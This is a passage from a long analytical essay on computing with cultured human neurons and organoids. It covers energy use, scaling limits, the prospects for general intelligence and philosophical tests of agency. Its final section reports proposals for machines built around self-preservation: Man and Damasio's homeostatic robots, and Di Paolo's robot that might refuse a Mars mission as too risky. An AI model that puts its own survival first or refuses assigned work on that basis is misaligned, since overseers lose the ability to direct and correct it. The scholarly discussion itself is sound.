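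A proponent could fairly object that the task is too small to show the neurons' strengths. It needs only 32 multiplications, so most of whatever capacity the 200,000 cells have goes unused. The calculation also includes the energy used by equipment that engineers have hardly begun to improve. But the cells alone use an estimated 0.00005 watts, or 0.0003 joules for a six-second move, which is close to the chip's figure. Neurons would therefore have no clear advantage on this task even if the equipment used no energy. They might have one on a task that is hard for silicon and easy for a culture, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a task.

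### Benchmarks published in 2026

In late August, IO+ reported that no published benchmark allowed a comparison between the Singapore rack and ordinary servers. Cortical Labs has since announced two more systems. The first, HIVE, was presented in October and links 15 CL1 units so that they can divide a task. Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, reports better performance and resilience on learning tasks. The scores are preliminary figures from the company, and the AI in the headline is again a DQN. The second system, which CNews described in November, is a robot dog that a culture steered to a target on a simple map.

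Neither announcement seems to have included a measurement of energy per task, and no benchmark published by December 2026 appears to compare a culture with a conventional chip at equal accuracy. HIVE could first be compared with a single CL1. Fifteen units draw about 340 watts at the median, so they would have to reach the same accuracy in less than a fifteenth of the time to use less energy than one unit alone.

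## Whether this could lead to general intelligence

In the introduction to *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, the Pong team wrote that, in theory, "generalized SBI" (synthetic biological intelligence) "may arrive before artificial general intelligence". The team's reasons were the efficiency of biological systems and their "evolutionary advantage". General intelligence usually means the ability to learn many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and artificial general intelligence would be a machine with that ability.

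In their 2025 review, Kagan and colleagues note that brains are the only systems known to have produced general intelligence. Brains also learn from few examples and use little power. Cultures contain the same kind of cell, so they might do the same if engineers found the right way to arrange and train them. But brains show only that neurons organised as a brain can support general intelligence. Whether the argument extends to cultures depends on how much of a brain's ability comes from its cells and how much from their organisation.

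The Pong team added that an artificial system would have to represent three state variables to match the complexity of living networks, and that none can. That may be true of single electronic components, but a computer can track as many variables as its memory allows. The standard equations for a spiking neuron have four, and a laptop can solve them. Patel and colleagues make a better argument for the power of single cells, citing work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate one human neuron. A culture may therefore need far fewer cells than an artificial network needs units, provided the cells are usefully connected.

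### The organoid intelligence programme

In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) set out the most detailed plan for making brain tissue compute, which grew out of a workshop in February 2022. They want to enlarge organoids from fewer than 100,000 cells to about 10 million, feed them through fine fluid channels and surround them with electrodes. They would then connect the organoids to sensors, such as retinas grown from stem cells, train them with feedback and eventually link them into networks.

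They expect faster decisions, continuous learning, and better use of energy and data, and the wider claim about general intelligence relies on these advantages. But they do not promise general intelligence, and they warn that words such as "intelligence" cannot be applied directly to simple cell cultures.

Their main evidence that brains need less data to learn comes from whole animals. People learn to tell "same" from "different" after about 10 examples and honeybees after about 100, while machine-learning systems tested in 2018 still could not after 10 million. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, trained on 160,000 games, which would take a person playing five hours a day more than 175 years.

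These comparisons are dated, since a modern language model can often learn a simple rule from a few examples in its instructions. But it can do this only because it has already trained on an enormous amount of text. Humans have a similar head start from evolution and years of life, so neither case measures how quickly a system learns from nothing. A newly grown culture has no years of experience, and in controlled comparisons it has outperformed only restricted programs in short games.

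Continuous learning may be the more important advantage. Artificial networks trained on one task after another often lose the ability to do the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Patel and colleagues describe how brains limit this forgetting by stabilising important synapses and replaying recent activity during rest and sleep. In National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, Smirnova compares a living network to "an ever-adapting web", but continuous learning also requires keeping what was learned. The pole-balancing organoids lost their gains within 45 minutes.

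### What a small brain has that a culture lacks

A larval zebrafish hunts prey and avoids predators with roughly 100,000 neurons, so useful behaviour doesn't require a network the size of a human brain. A CL1 culture has about 200,000 neurons, and the Pong team put roughly a million human cells on each chip, close to the number of neurons in a honeybee. Yet these cultures are far less capable than either animal, so they must lack something other than enough cells.

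Much of a brain's organisation comes from evolution. A fish's genes guide the connections from its eyes to the parts of its brain that control swimming, so it can turn towards food without first trying every possible wiring. Scattered cells on a chip have to form new connections without that plan. A brain also has specialised regions. In mammals, for example, the hippocampus helps to store memories of events, and the cortex draws on them later.

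Brains also release chemicals such as dopamine, which can signal to many synapses at once that an outcome was better than expected. The local timing rules in a culture's synapses don't provide this information, so experimenters try to supply it with electrical feedback.

Finally, an animal learns through its body. Turning its head changes what it sees in a regular way, so its movements give it thousands of chances a day to learn how its actions affect what it senses. People learn this way for years before they can do most of the things we associate with general intelligence. A culture, by contrast, receives a few channels of pulses and usually lives for months.

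### Can engineers supply the organisation?

Proponents accept that a random network is not enough. Kagan and colleagues want to find what they call a minimal viable brain, the smallest set of cell types that can do a given kind of information processing. They expect different functions to need different sets. Patel and colleagues describe three ways to add structure:

- **Assembloids** are organoids of different brain regions that researchers grow separately and fuse. Axons and migrating cells then cross between them.
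- **Connectoids** are organoids in separate chambers, joined by narrow channels through which their axons grow.
- **Bioengineered intelligence** is their name for small circuits that need not resemble any part of a brain. Researchers use patterned surfaces or tiny walls to control which groups of cells connect.

In Sumi and colleagues' word-recognition experiment, the cultures with more clearly separated groups of neurons gave better results. This is some evidence that engineers can improve a culture by controlling its layout. But the test used only two spoken words and a trained readout, which is far from a network that can learn many tasks.

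Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence. They argue that even the most advanced assembloids are disorganised inside, because they lack the signals that mark a cell's position in an embryo and direct what it becomes. Fusing two regions can connect them without forming the precise circuits that make the connection useful.

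The claim that biology might reach general intelligence first also has a problem. If researchers discovered which arrangement of neurons produces general intelligence, they could try to build it in software or electronics, where they can set each connection directly. Without knowing the arrangement, they would have to hope that the cells form it on their own. Proponents can reply that the cells carry inherited instructions, and that organoids form layers and varied cell types without anyone specifying each connection. This is a real advantage over silicon, but its size depends on how much of a brain's organisation those instructions can produce outside an embryo.

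### Getting oxygen to the middle

Larger organoids would make room for more regions, but they are hard to keep alive. Without blood vessels, they depend on oxygen diffusing in from the surface, and the cells along the way use it up. Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids*, estimate that only cells within about 200 to 400 micrometres of the surface get enough oxygen. *Modeling Alzheimer's disease using human cell derived brain organoids and 3D models* gives a greater depth, about 600 micrometres, but adds that some researchers study only the outer 250 because the tissue below is often dying.

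Simple geometry shows why this limits size. In a solid ball of radius r, the share of the volume within a depth d of the surface is

1 − ((r − d) / r)³

The table uses a depth of 300 micrometres, the figure in Smirnova and colleagues' plan.

| Diameter of the ball | Share within 300 micrometres of the surface |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 100% |
| 1 mm | 94% |
| 2.3 mm | 60% |
| 4 mm | 39% |
| 10 mm | 17% |

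Smirnova and colleagues' current organoids are less than half a millimetre across. At the same density, 10 million cells would form a ball about 2.3 millimetres across, and about 40 per cent of it would be too deep to get enough oxygen and nutrients. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as that ball would have cells.

According to Vijakumaran and colleagues, one model puts the size limit for a uniform ball of neurons at about 1.4 millimetres, yet real organoids often reach 2 to 4. In organoids, the most active neurons tend to settle near the surface, while the inside contains fluid or cells that need less oxygen. Growth is difficult to sustain beyond 4 or 5 millimetres. The organoids in *An Efficient Organoid Cutting Method for Long-Term Culture and High-Throughput Analyses* reached 6 to 8 millimetres over four or five months, but their cores were dead.

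Low oxygen also hinders the development of cells that survive. In one experiment described by Vijakumaran and colleagues, restoring oxygen made cells divide again but did not bring back the lost mature neurons. They say that organoids rarely develop beyond the equivalent of the early second trimester of pregnancy. The cutting study, however, reported that organoids at 150 days resembled a brain after birth. How mature an organoid appears may depend on which features researchers compare, since a cell can express mature genes without belonging to a mature circuit.

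Researchers can cut organoids into slices 200 to 500 micrometres thick and keep one side exposed to air. This brings oxygen to the inside, but the slices lose much of the thickness that distinguishes an organoid from a flat culture. Smirnova and colleagues' fluid channels are meant to act as blood vessels, so that the organoid doesn't have to be sliced. Another option is to join small organoids. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* that 20 of them could be about the size of a mouse brain. They would still have to connect much as a mouse's brain regions do.

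### Too few electrodes to teach every cell

The CL1 has about one usable electrode for every 3,300 neurons. At that ratio, a culture with as many neurons as a human brain would need about 26 million electrodes.

Probes that enter the tissue would help, but not enough to follow every cell. Smirnova and colleagues consider a needle-like device with four prongs. In an organoid 1 millimetre across, about 500 of its electrodes would touch tissue, and 384 could record at a time. About 14 per cent of the cells would lie close enough to detect, but most neurons are silent most of the time, and even the best probes pick up fewer than 1 per cent of those within range. The device would therefore follow at most about one cell in 700.

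An interface with cultured neurons may not need an electrode for every cell. Smirnova and colleagues point out that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, use only 10 to 22 electrodes. A brain also has far fewer nerve fibres coming from its senses than neurons inside it. But a cochlear implant sends signals to an auditory system that is already organised. In a culture, experimenters have to use the same few electrodes both to create useful organisation and to send signals.

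Artificial networks are much easier to train because their usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how each connection contributed to an error and in which direction to adjust it. Smirnova and colleagues accept that backpropagation would be impossible in an organoid and suggest learning from feedback instead. Assuming a fairly modest 1,000 synapses for each of 200,000 neurons, there would be 200 million connections to adjust, and a burst of pulses after a good move does not indicate how any particular one should change.

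### Every culture has to learn for itself

*Human Brain Organoids-on-Chip* explains that organoids grown from the same stem cells under the same conditions can still differ in size, shape, cell types and activity. Some fail altogether, and in the cutting study 18 to 38 per cent were largely dead within the first few weeks. A training method therefore has to work despite these differences or be adjusted for each organoid.

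Even the cultures that survive eventually die, and whatever they have learned is lost. A company that has trained an artificial network can copy its weights to a thousand computers, and each copy will have exactly the same abilities, but it would have to train a thousand cultures one by one. If each culture took 10 hours to train and lived for six months, the company would have to do 10,000 hours of training twice a year.

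Copying a trained culture would require measuring the strengths of its synapses and reproducing them in a second culture with the same wiring. Sixty electrodes cannot do this for 200 million connections. Patel and colleagues propose building digital twins, which are software models updated with recordings from a living culture. An accurate enough twin could preserve what the culture had learned, but anyone who wanted to use the skill could then run the software and would no longer need the cells.

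Copying would matter less if every new culture reliably learned its task within minutes. That could be enough for a simple controller, but a general system would have to learn much more within its short life.

### How far behind the cultures are

In late 2026, a single language model can write working software, translate between dozens of languages and solve difficult mathematics problems. People disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence, but it is a broad range of abilities. Cultures of human neurons returned about 53 per cent of balls in a simplified game of Pong. The best organoids could keep a simulated pole upright for about 20 seconds on a fair share of attempts. In the best grid-world recordings, 53 per cent of choices among three possible actions were correct. In each experiment, the researchers chose one task and designed the inputs and outputs around it.

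A general biological system is therefore unlikely to arrive before a digital one. Researchers can expand digital systems by adding hardware, and can copy, inspect and retrain them. Even Patel and colleagues, some of whom work for Cortical Labs, say that neuromorphic chips, which imitate spiking neurons in electronics, currently scale better than living tissue and are more robust. This doesn't rule out general intelligence in cultures, but their proponents need evidence of faster progress as well as the example of the brain.

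Nestor and Wilson want researchers to drop the term "organoid intelligence." They argue that the term implies electrical activity and plasticity are already a form of intelligence, and that inflated claims could damage public trust and bring unnecessary regulation. Nestor has an interest in avoiding such regulation because he is chief scientific officer of a company that works with brain organoids, but that doesn't affect their anatomical argument, which others can check.

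They also make a weaker argument, comparing organoid computing with drug development, where the cost of each new medicine has doubled about every nine years despite better science. The comparison is a useful warning that biological systems are unpredictable. But drug costs also reflect clinical trials, safety rules and competition from existing medicines, so we can't infer from them how quickly a cell culture can improve as a computer.

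The start-ups have also drawn criticism from within organoid research. In The New York Times (2025), the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca says a few companies that want to build AI computers around organoids are making big claims. He had just joined 16 other scientists in calling for worldwide oversight of organoid research, and he thinks that oversight should be based on what organoids actually are.

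### Combining cells with AI

In a hybrid system, the cells would need to do only part of the work. Barros and colleagues propose a coordinating program that divides work between a culture and an AI system, which adapt to each other. They describe three arrangements. In the first, the two compete, with the AI generating harder patterns as the cells adapt. In the second, they share a task, and in the third, they depend on each other so closely that neither could finish the task alone.

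Their example of a shared task is guiding a robot through an unfamiliar place. The cells would turn rapidly changing signals from touch and movement sensors into patterns of activity. The AI would read those patterns, remember the route, keep a map, avoid collisions and choose the next move. This might make a good robot, but the software would handle the memory and planning, which matter most for general intelligence.

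Other groups are working on closer connections. The European Neu-ChiP project, as Patel and colleagues describe it, joins cortical neurons to a neuromorphic chip. Spikes from the chip alter the neurons' firing, and the neurons' output updates the chip's weights. Such a system could combine the adaptability of living tissue with a memory that engineers can save.

Barros and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that a hybrid can do something neither part could do alone. To test it, researchers would have to replace the culture with a simulated network, retrain the whole system and compare the results. As with the Doom system, showing that the system fails without the culture's signals would not be enough. A capable language model on the software side could easily account for most of the system's general ability.

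### What would count as progress

A higher score at Pong would be useful, but it would say little about generality. Smirnova and colleagues suggest borrowing tests of lifelong learning, in which a system meets a sequence of tasks. The main thing to look for is transfer, meaning that learning one task makes another easier. Researchers could measure it as

saving = 1 − (attempts needed after learning task A / attempts needed without task A)

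Suppose cultures that have learned task A need 60 attempts to master task B, 40 per cent fewer than the 100 that comparison cultures need. As usual, the comparison cultures would have to be the same age and have received the same number of pulses, unrelated to success, and the encoding and decoding would have to stay fixed.

The "same or different" task would make a good first test. A culture could receive two trains of pulses and learn to give one response if their rates matched and another if they did not. The researchers would then test it with rates it had never received. It would succeed only if it had learned the relation rather than memorised particular pairs. If it could then learn a second rule, rest overnight and still apply the first, it would have shown both transfer and lasting memory.

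Repeating the test with larger cultures would help show whether adding neurons improves learning. If cultures with ten times as many neurons consistently learned faster or mastered more rules, that trend could be extrapolated to still larger cultures. Several laboratories would need to find the same trend in newly grown tissue and report the results of every culture.

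## Whether a trained culture is an agent

A system can be an agent without being very intelligent. Philosophers often use a bacterium swimming towards food as an example of a simple agent, though it has no neurons. A culture that plays Pong might therefore be an agent even if cultures never learn to do anything much harder.

Whether a trained culture is an agent depends on what "agent" means. In the loosest sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour tracks a goal. A stricter sense also requires internal adaptation, meaning that the system's own activity changes how it responds later. In the strictest sense, an agent has goals of its own, not only goals that a designer or user has given it.

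*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the term "functional agency" for a combination of goal-tracking and adaptation. A functional agent chooses the means but not the end, and it has to change its behaviour when its actions start to have different results. An ordinary thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater can't adapt, so it will keep cooling a cold room.

The Pong cultures track a goal weakly, since they returned only slightly more balls than chips without neurons. Swapping the "up" and "down" motor regions halfway through a session would be the equivalent of rewiring the thermostat. After the swap, a culture that relied on a reflex would keep missing, while one that adapted would recover.

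### Three ways of processing information

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), Kagan, Baccetti and colleagues argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency. The best poker player can lose because of bad cards, and two systems can behave alike for different reasons. The researchers propose looking instead at what a system does to the information it receives.

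They divide systems into three classes. In the equations, I is the input, R is the response and e is random noise.

**Class I** systems scale their input:

R = aI + e

The factor a may drift over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows a can estimate the input from the response. If a is 2 and the response is 6, the input was 3, give or take the noise.

**Class II** systems apply a fixed transformation, T:

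R = T[I] + e

T can filter the input, cut it off at a threshold or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs. Suppose a device adds half of its last response to each new input. If the input is always 4, the first four responses are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, even though the rule stays the same.

In **Class III** systems, the transformation changes with the system's own activity:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + eₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

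Here G is the rule that updates T after each response. Suppose a device multiplies its input by 2 at first, but reduces this factor by 10% whenever its response is above 5. Repeated inputs of 4 then produce responses of 8, 7.2, 6.48 and so on, until the response is 5 or less.

Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents. They stress that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. They are less careful when they describe adaptivity as "a minimal expression of agency" and write of "Class III agency", which makes the condition sound like a definition.

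### What the simulations measured

The paper illustrates the classes with three simulated devices and includes no data from living neurons.

The Class I device, a "thermostatic switch", multiplies its input by one of two factors. A timer switches between the factors regardless of the input. The device is closer to an amplifier on a timer than to a thermostat, because it doesn't control a temperature.

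The Class II device is a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received:

resistance = R_off × (1 − η) + R_on × η

The state η changes with the applied voltage and fades without it. With invented values of 100 ohms for R_off and 10 ohms for R_on, the resistance falls from 100 to 55 ohms as η rises from 0 to 0.5, so 11 volts drives 0.2 amperes through the device instead of 0.11. Kagan and colleagues still put the memristor in Class II because the equations for its resistance and state never change.

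The Class III device is a memristor that also amplifies its input and adds an offset to it. The amplification and offset change slowly, depending on how the device's recent activity compares with targets the researchers set. This imitates how biological receptors adjust their sensitivity.

The researchers plotted each device's output against a repeating input. The switch produced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor produced a loop, because its output depended on whether the input had been rising or falling, and the loop stayed the same each time the input repeated. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually moved and changed shape.

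To follow such changes over time, they fitted a straight line to successive four-second stretches of data:

output ≈ m × input + b

They fed in a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The value of m settled at a constant in the ordinary memristor and rose in the adaptive one. They also gave the devices a repeated square wave and measured the delay between changes in input and output. The delay was zero for the switch, constant for the ordinary memristor and slowly growing for the adaptive one.

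Kagan and colleagues say they are not trying to quantify adaptivity precisely, and the measures would be hard to interpret in a culture. A change in m need not mean that the rule has changed. They list the low-pass filter, a circuit that weakens fast signals, as a Class II system. For a simple filter of this kind, fitting a line over whole cycles gives

m = 1 / (1 + (f / f₀)²)

where f is the input frequency and f₀ is a constant of the circuit. If f₀ is 1 cycle per second, m falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the wave speeds up, even though nothing in the circuit has changed. Repeating the same input, as they did with the square wave, avoids this problem.

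Drift is harder to deal with. Class I allows the factor a to change for outside reasons, so a culture that responds differently because its fluid is evaporating does not meet the Class III condition. The change has to come from the culture's own activity. To test this, researchers could give two groups of cultures the same pulses while a drug stops one group from firing. If, once the drug was gone, responses to test pulses had changed only in the undrugged group, that group's own firing probably contributed to the change.

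### Which systems meet the condition?

Even the thermostat is difficult to classify. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although these are two names for much the same device. Class II fits better because, if the heater is on, we know that the room is cold but not its exact temperature. Many thermostats also have a simple memory. If one switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, the heater may be on or off at 20 degrees, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

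| System | What its own activity changes | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Whether the heater is on | No |
| Ordinary memristor | Its resistance | No, according to Kagan and colleagues |
| Language model with fixed weights | The text it responds to | Depends on how we describe it |
| Model that keeps training | Its weights | Yes |
| Neuronal culture | Its synapses and excitability | Yes |

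A language model with fixed weights applies the same calculation each time it replies, so its rule never changes if we count the whole conversation as the input. But if a user asks for all further answers in French, the same question will then get a different answer, and we could just as well say that the earlier conversation has changed how the model transforms a new question. The model's own replies are part of the conversation too, so the change depends partly on its output, as Class III requires. The change disappears when the conversation ends, but the definition doesn't specify how long a change must last.

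Kagan and colleagues don't discuss this case. They do put recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, in Class III, even though the weights of such networks are usually fixed after training. If a change in activity is enough to put a recurrent network in Class III, a change in context should be enough for a language model. But then the memristor's changing state should also be enough, and they say it isn't.

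The same difficulty arises for any Class III system with a fixed update rule G, because we can treat T as part of the system's memory. A fixed rule then determines the response from the memory and the new input, and G updates the memory. Since neither rule changes, this also describes a Class II system. In the earlier example, we could treat the device's shrinking factor as part of its rule or as a number in its memory.

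Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that there is no neutral answer to whether a system is an agent. For example, a program with a fixed rule for choosing actions adapts if adapting means acting differently in different situations, but not if it means changing the rule. They argue that a system's boundary, the source of its actions and its goals also depend on an observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues reject this view in a footnote because it would mean that agency isn't an objective feature of a system. Their objection is a reason to want a better criterion, but it doesn't provide one.

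Timescale might help distinguish state from rule. In a culture, spikes last milliseconds and bursts perhaps seconds, while changes in synapses can last for hours, so we could reasonably call the firing "state" and the synapses "rule". The distinction is still a matter of degree, and a long conversation with a language model can last longer than the pole-balancing organoids kept their gains.

### Does it admit too much?

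Even a river might satisfy the Class III equations. Rain is the input and the flow of water is the output. The flow deepens the channel, which changes how the river responds to later rain. This doesn't contradict the paper's claim, because things that aren't agents can still meet a necessary condition for agency.

But meeting the condition can't show that training turned a culture into an agent, or that a culture is more of an agent than a program. An untrained culture meets the condition as easily as a trained one, because synapses change with activity whether or not there is a task. The software that competed with the cultures at Pong also meets it, since it adjusted its weights according to the results of its moves.

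The condition may also exclude too much. Kagan and colleagues say a thermostat is not a true agent because it can't evaluate alternatives. A chess program can compare millions of possible moves without changing its rules. If it isn't an agent either, the reason must be something other than an inability to evaluate alternatives.

### An individual with its own norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require much more in *Defining Agency* (2009). They say an agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple systems. The table gives their verdicts on five cases.

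| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the process benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the interaction described. The person with a tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor isn't an action.

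**Individuality.** Barandiaran and colleagues require the system itself to produce the boundary between it and its surroundings, since an observer can draw a boundary around anything, such as a desk and the lamp on it. They look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps keep at least one other going, and would run down if separated from the rest. A living cell is a clear case, because its chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together.

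Each neuron in the Pong culture is an individual in this sense. It's less clear that the whole culture is. Neurons and supporting cells help each other survive, but many survive when researchers separate them to make a culture. The network's activity is a better candidate. A burst of firing spreads because many neurons excite one another, and it stops if they lose contact. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly allow large-scale patterns of neural activity to count. Someone would still have to show that a particular pattern in the Pong culture keeps itself going and distinguishes itself from the activity around it.

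**Active source.** Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to supply most of the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. What matters is that the agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. They write the interaction as

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

where S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment, so each affects the other. An agent can also change some condition p of this interaction:

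Δp = H(S)

A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but the diver used her muscles to start her fall.

The culture does fairly well on the requirement that an agent be an active source. It fires without any input, and during play its firing affects the pulses it receives next. But the software turns any imbalance between the motor regions into movement. A tremor also counts as an active source, so meeting this requirement doesn't show that the culture is trying to do anything.

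The culture has the most trouble meeting the requirement that an agent have its **own norms**. Kagan's team chose both the goal and the feedback, and the cells received the same nutrients whether they hit or missed. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems should not count as models of agency if they only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a function someone has set for them to optimise. In their view, an agent has to benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that matters for its continued activity.

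The team could also have reversed the feedback, giving random pulses after hits and the regular burst after misses. On their theory, the culture should then have learned to miss the ball, so hitting it can't be a goal of the cells themselves.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply similar requirements to language models. They conclude that these models do not produce themselves or generate their own norms, and only partly originate their interactions. A culture is more plausibly an individual because it consists of living cells, but its goal in Pong came from outside, as a program's would.

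### Is avoiding random pulses a goal of the culture?

The best reply is that the culture has a different goal from its experimenters. They wanted it to hit the ball, but according to the free energy principle, it was trying to avoid unpredictable input and hit the ball only as a means to that. Similarly, a dog that sits for a biscuit doesn't care about sitting, but it is still an agent with its own goal of getting the biscuit.

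Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020) give this reply some independent support in *Neural Autopoiesis*. They grew small cultures of 47 to 110 rat cells on a chip that could usually pick out individual neurons, and connected them to a simulated robot. Earlier work had suggested that cultures learn actions that stop stimulation. Masumori and colleagues found that when a culture could not learn such an action, it tended to respond less and less to the stimulation pulses. They describe this avoidance of stimulation as an intrinsic motivation. On their interpretation, the network treats neurons it can control as part of itself and those it can't control as outside.

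Their explanation relies on the timing rule for synapses. Suppose pulses make neuron A fire, and neuron B's firing stops the pulses. B fires just after A, so the rule strengthens the connection from A to B, and B is more likely to stop the pulses next time. If B's firing instead starts the pulses, B fires before A and the connection weakens.

Masumori and colleagues reproduced the ignoring in simulations with an uneven version of this rule. In one example, weakening was 1.1 times as strong as strengthening at its peak and had a time constant of 24 steps instead of 20. The total effect of each is roughly its peak multiplied by its time constant, or 26 for weakening and 20 for strengthening, so the connection between two neurons that fire at unrelated times will weaken on average. This may help explain how a network comes to disregard input it can't control.

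Nobody programmed the real cells to avoid pulses, so in one sense the tendency is their own. A simple mechanism explains it, but that doesn't make it less their own, since chemistry also explains how a bacterium finds food.

However, Masumori and colleagues say that the culture's goal is to avoid stimulation, while the Pong team says that it is to avoid unpredictability. In Pong, a hit brought more pulses than a miss, but they were weaker and came over a much shorter time. When a miss brought silence instead, cultures that simply avoided stimulation should have learned to miss, but the cultures did not get worse at the game.

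It's also too easy to find a goal that fits a system's behavior. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees. To be more than a description, the culture's supposed goal should predict what it will do in new situations. For example, researchers could let a culture choose between regular and random pulses, then repeatedly swap which action produces which kind of pulse. They would also need to vary the strength and number of pulses to distinguish a preference for predictability from a preference for less stimulation.

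Even a reliable preference might not be a norm in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, because such a norm has to make a difference to the system that follows it. A bacterium that never finds food dies. A Pong culture that keeps missing the ball receives more random pulses, but nothing suggests that these threaten its cells.

A proponent can answer that the pulses threaten the culture's pattern of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent could act to preserve its habits or the organisation of its neural activity, and that survival need not be the only basis for norms. They say life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. If a pattern of firing in the Pong culture maintained itself, and the culture hit the ball because doing so protected the pattern, there would be a serious case for calling the culture an agent in their sense.

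On the simpler account of the Pong result, random pulses disrupt unsuccessful patterns, and successful ones persist because they are left undisturbed. The culture does nothing to protect them. To distinguish this from an account in which the culture does protect them, researchers could slightly disturb a successful pattern and see whether the network actively restores it, including in situations where the pattern would not return on its own.

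Whether a trained culture is an agent depends on what "agent" means. If tracking a goal is enough, trained cultures are agents in a weak sense. They also clearly adapt, as many programs do. They have not been shown to have goals of their own, and the people who built the game set the goal that the cultures are best known for pursuing.

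## Whether agency requires a drive to survive

Unlike a bacterium, a Pong culture does not depend on its own actions to stay alive. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference decides whether a system can have goals of its own. They argue that things can matter only to a being that must act to keep existing. If they are right, a culture will never gain its own goals from training at Pong, nor will a program gain them from more computing power. Critics reply that goals can also come from a designer, natural selection or learning, and that a system can pursue them with no stake in its own survival.

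### Why survival might be the source of goals

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the argument from metabolism in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by staying as it is, but an organism must constantly replace its own material or die. Food is therefore good for an organism, and poison bad for it, in a way that nothing is good or bad for a stone.

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the kind of organisation that makes this possible and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell, which builds its own membrane. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars, and people have to build and repair the factory itself.

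Varela later argued that this organisation gives living things purposes of their own. *Living systems*, a paper critical of this idea, names Varela, Evan Thompson (a philosopher) and Ezequiel Di Paolo (a cognitive scientist) as the idea's most notable defenders. Their position is a form of what they call the enactive approach.

Di Paolo (2005) pointed out in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that the argument has a gap because autopoiesis is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store runs out, and one cell has 80 units left while another has 5. Both are still producing themselves, so both are equally autopoietic. Autopoiesis alone doesn't explain why the second cell is worse off, or why it should do anything about it.

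He therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system detects whether it is moving towards the limit of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before reaching it. If the second cell uses one unit an hour, it has five hours left. An adaptive cell would detect the fall and swim towards sugar. A cell that drifted into sugar by chance would also survive, but without regulating itself.

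Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a related tension that Di Paolo sees in every cell. A cell has to take in matter and energy to produce itself, but keep them out to stay distinct from its surroundings. It can do both only by adjusting what passes through its membrane as conditions change.

Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a machine, too, could care about its own survival if its parts depended on one another and on the outside world, and if those dependencies could fail. He imagines a robot whose skills weaken when it doesn't use them and which overheats when it does. It needs those skills to cool itself and recharge, so every task has a downside for it. Such a robot might put off a job until tomorrow, or refuse to go to Mars because the trip is too risky.

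The argument explains well how goals could exist before designers or minds. It is harder to show that survival is the only possible source of goals. People care about many things that do not help them survive, and some die for a cause. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its colony usually dies. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of an organism's genes, and the individual's survival is often just a means to that.

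A defender of the survival requirement can answer that bees and people are still living things, and that their other concerns grew out of more basic ones. Those concerns may have developed that way, but this doesn't show that every concern must. A defender can also follow Barandiaran and colleagues in counting the preservation of habits as well as of the body. This covers the person who dies for a cause, but it makes "survival" mean the persistence of almost any organised activity, so the requirement excludes far fewer machines.

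### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) apply a similar idea to machine design. They write that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals these are. They propose machines that have self-preservation as an overarching goal and pursue it through homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions within the range needed for survival.

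A metal robot that technicians keep charged and repaired has little to protect itself from. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains how soft materials could change that. A robot with sensors in a soft skin could detect a cut that threatened the parts underneath and start a repair. Deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, would let the robot connect its internal condition with its surroundings, so it might learn, for instance, that touching thorns often leads to damage.

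Man and Damasio expect such a robot to cope better with unforeseen dangers. They suggest that its basic goals and values "would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". They also think it might have something like feelings, which raises the separate issue of consciousness.

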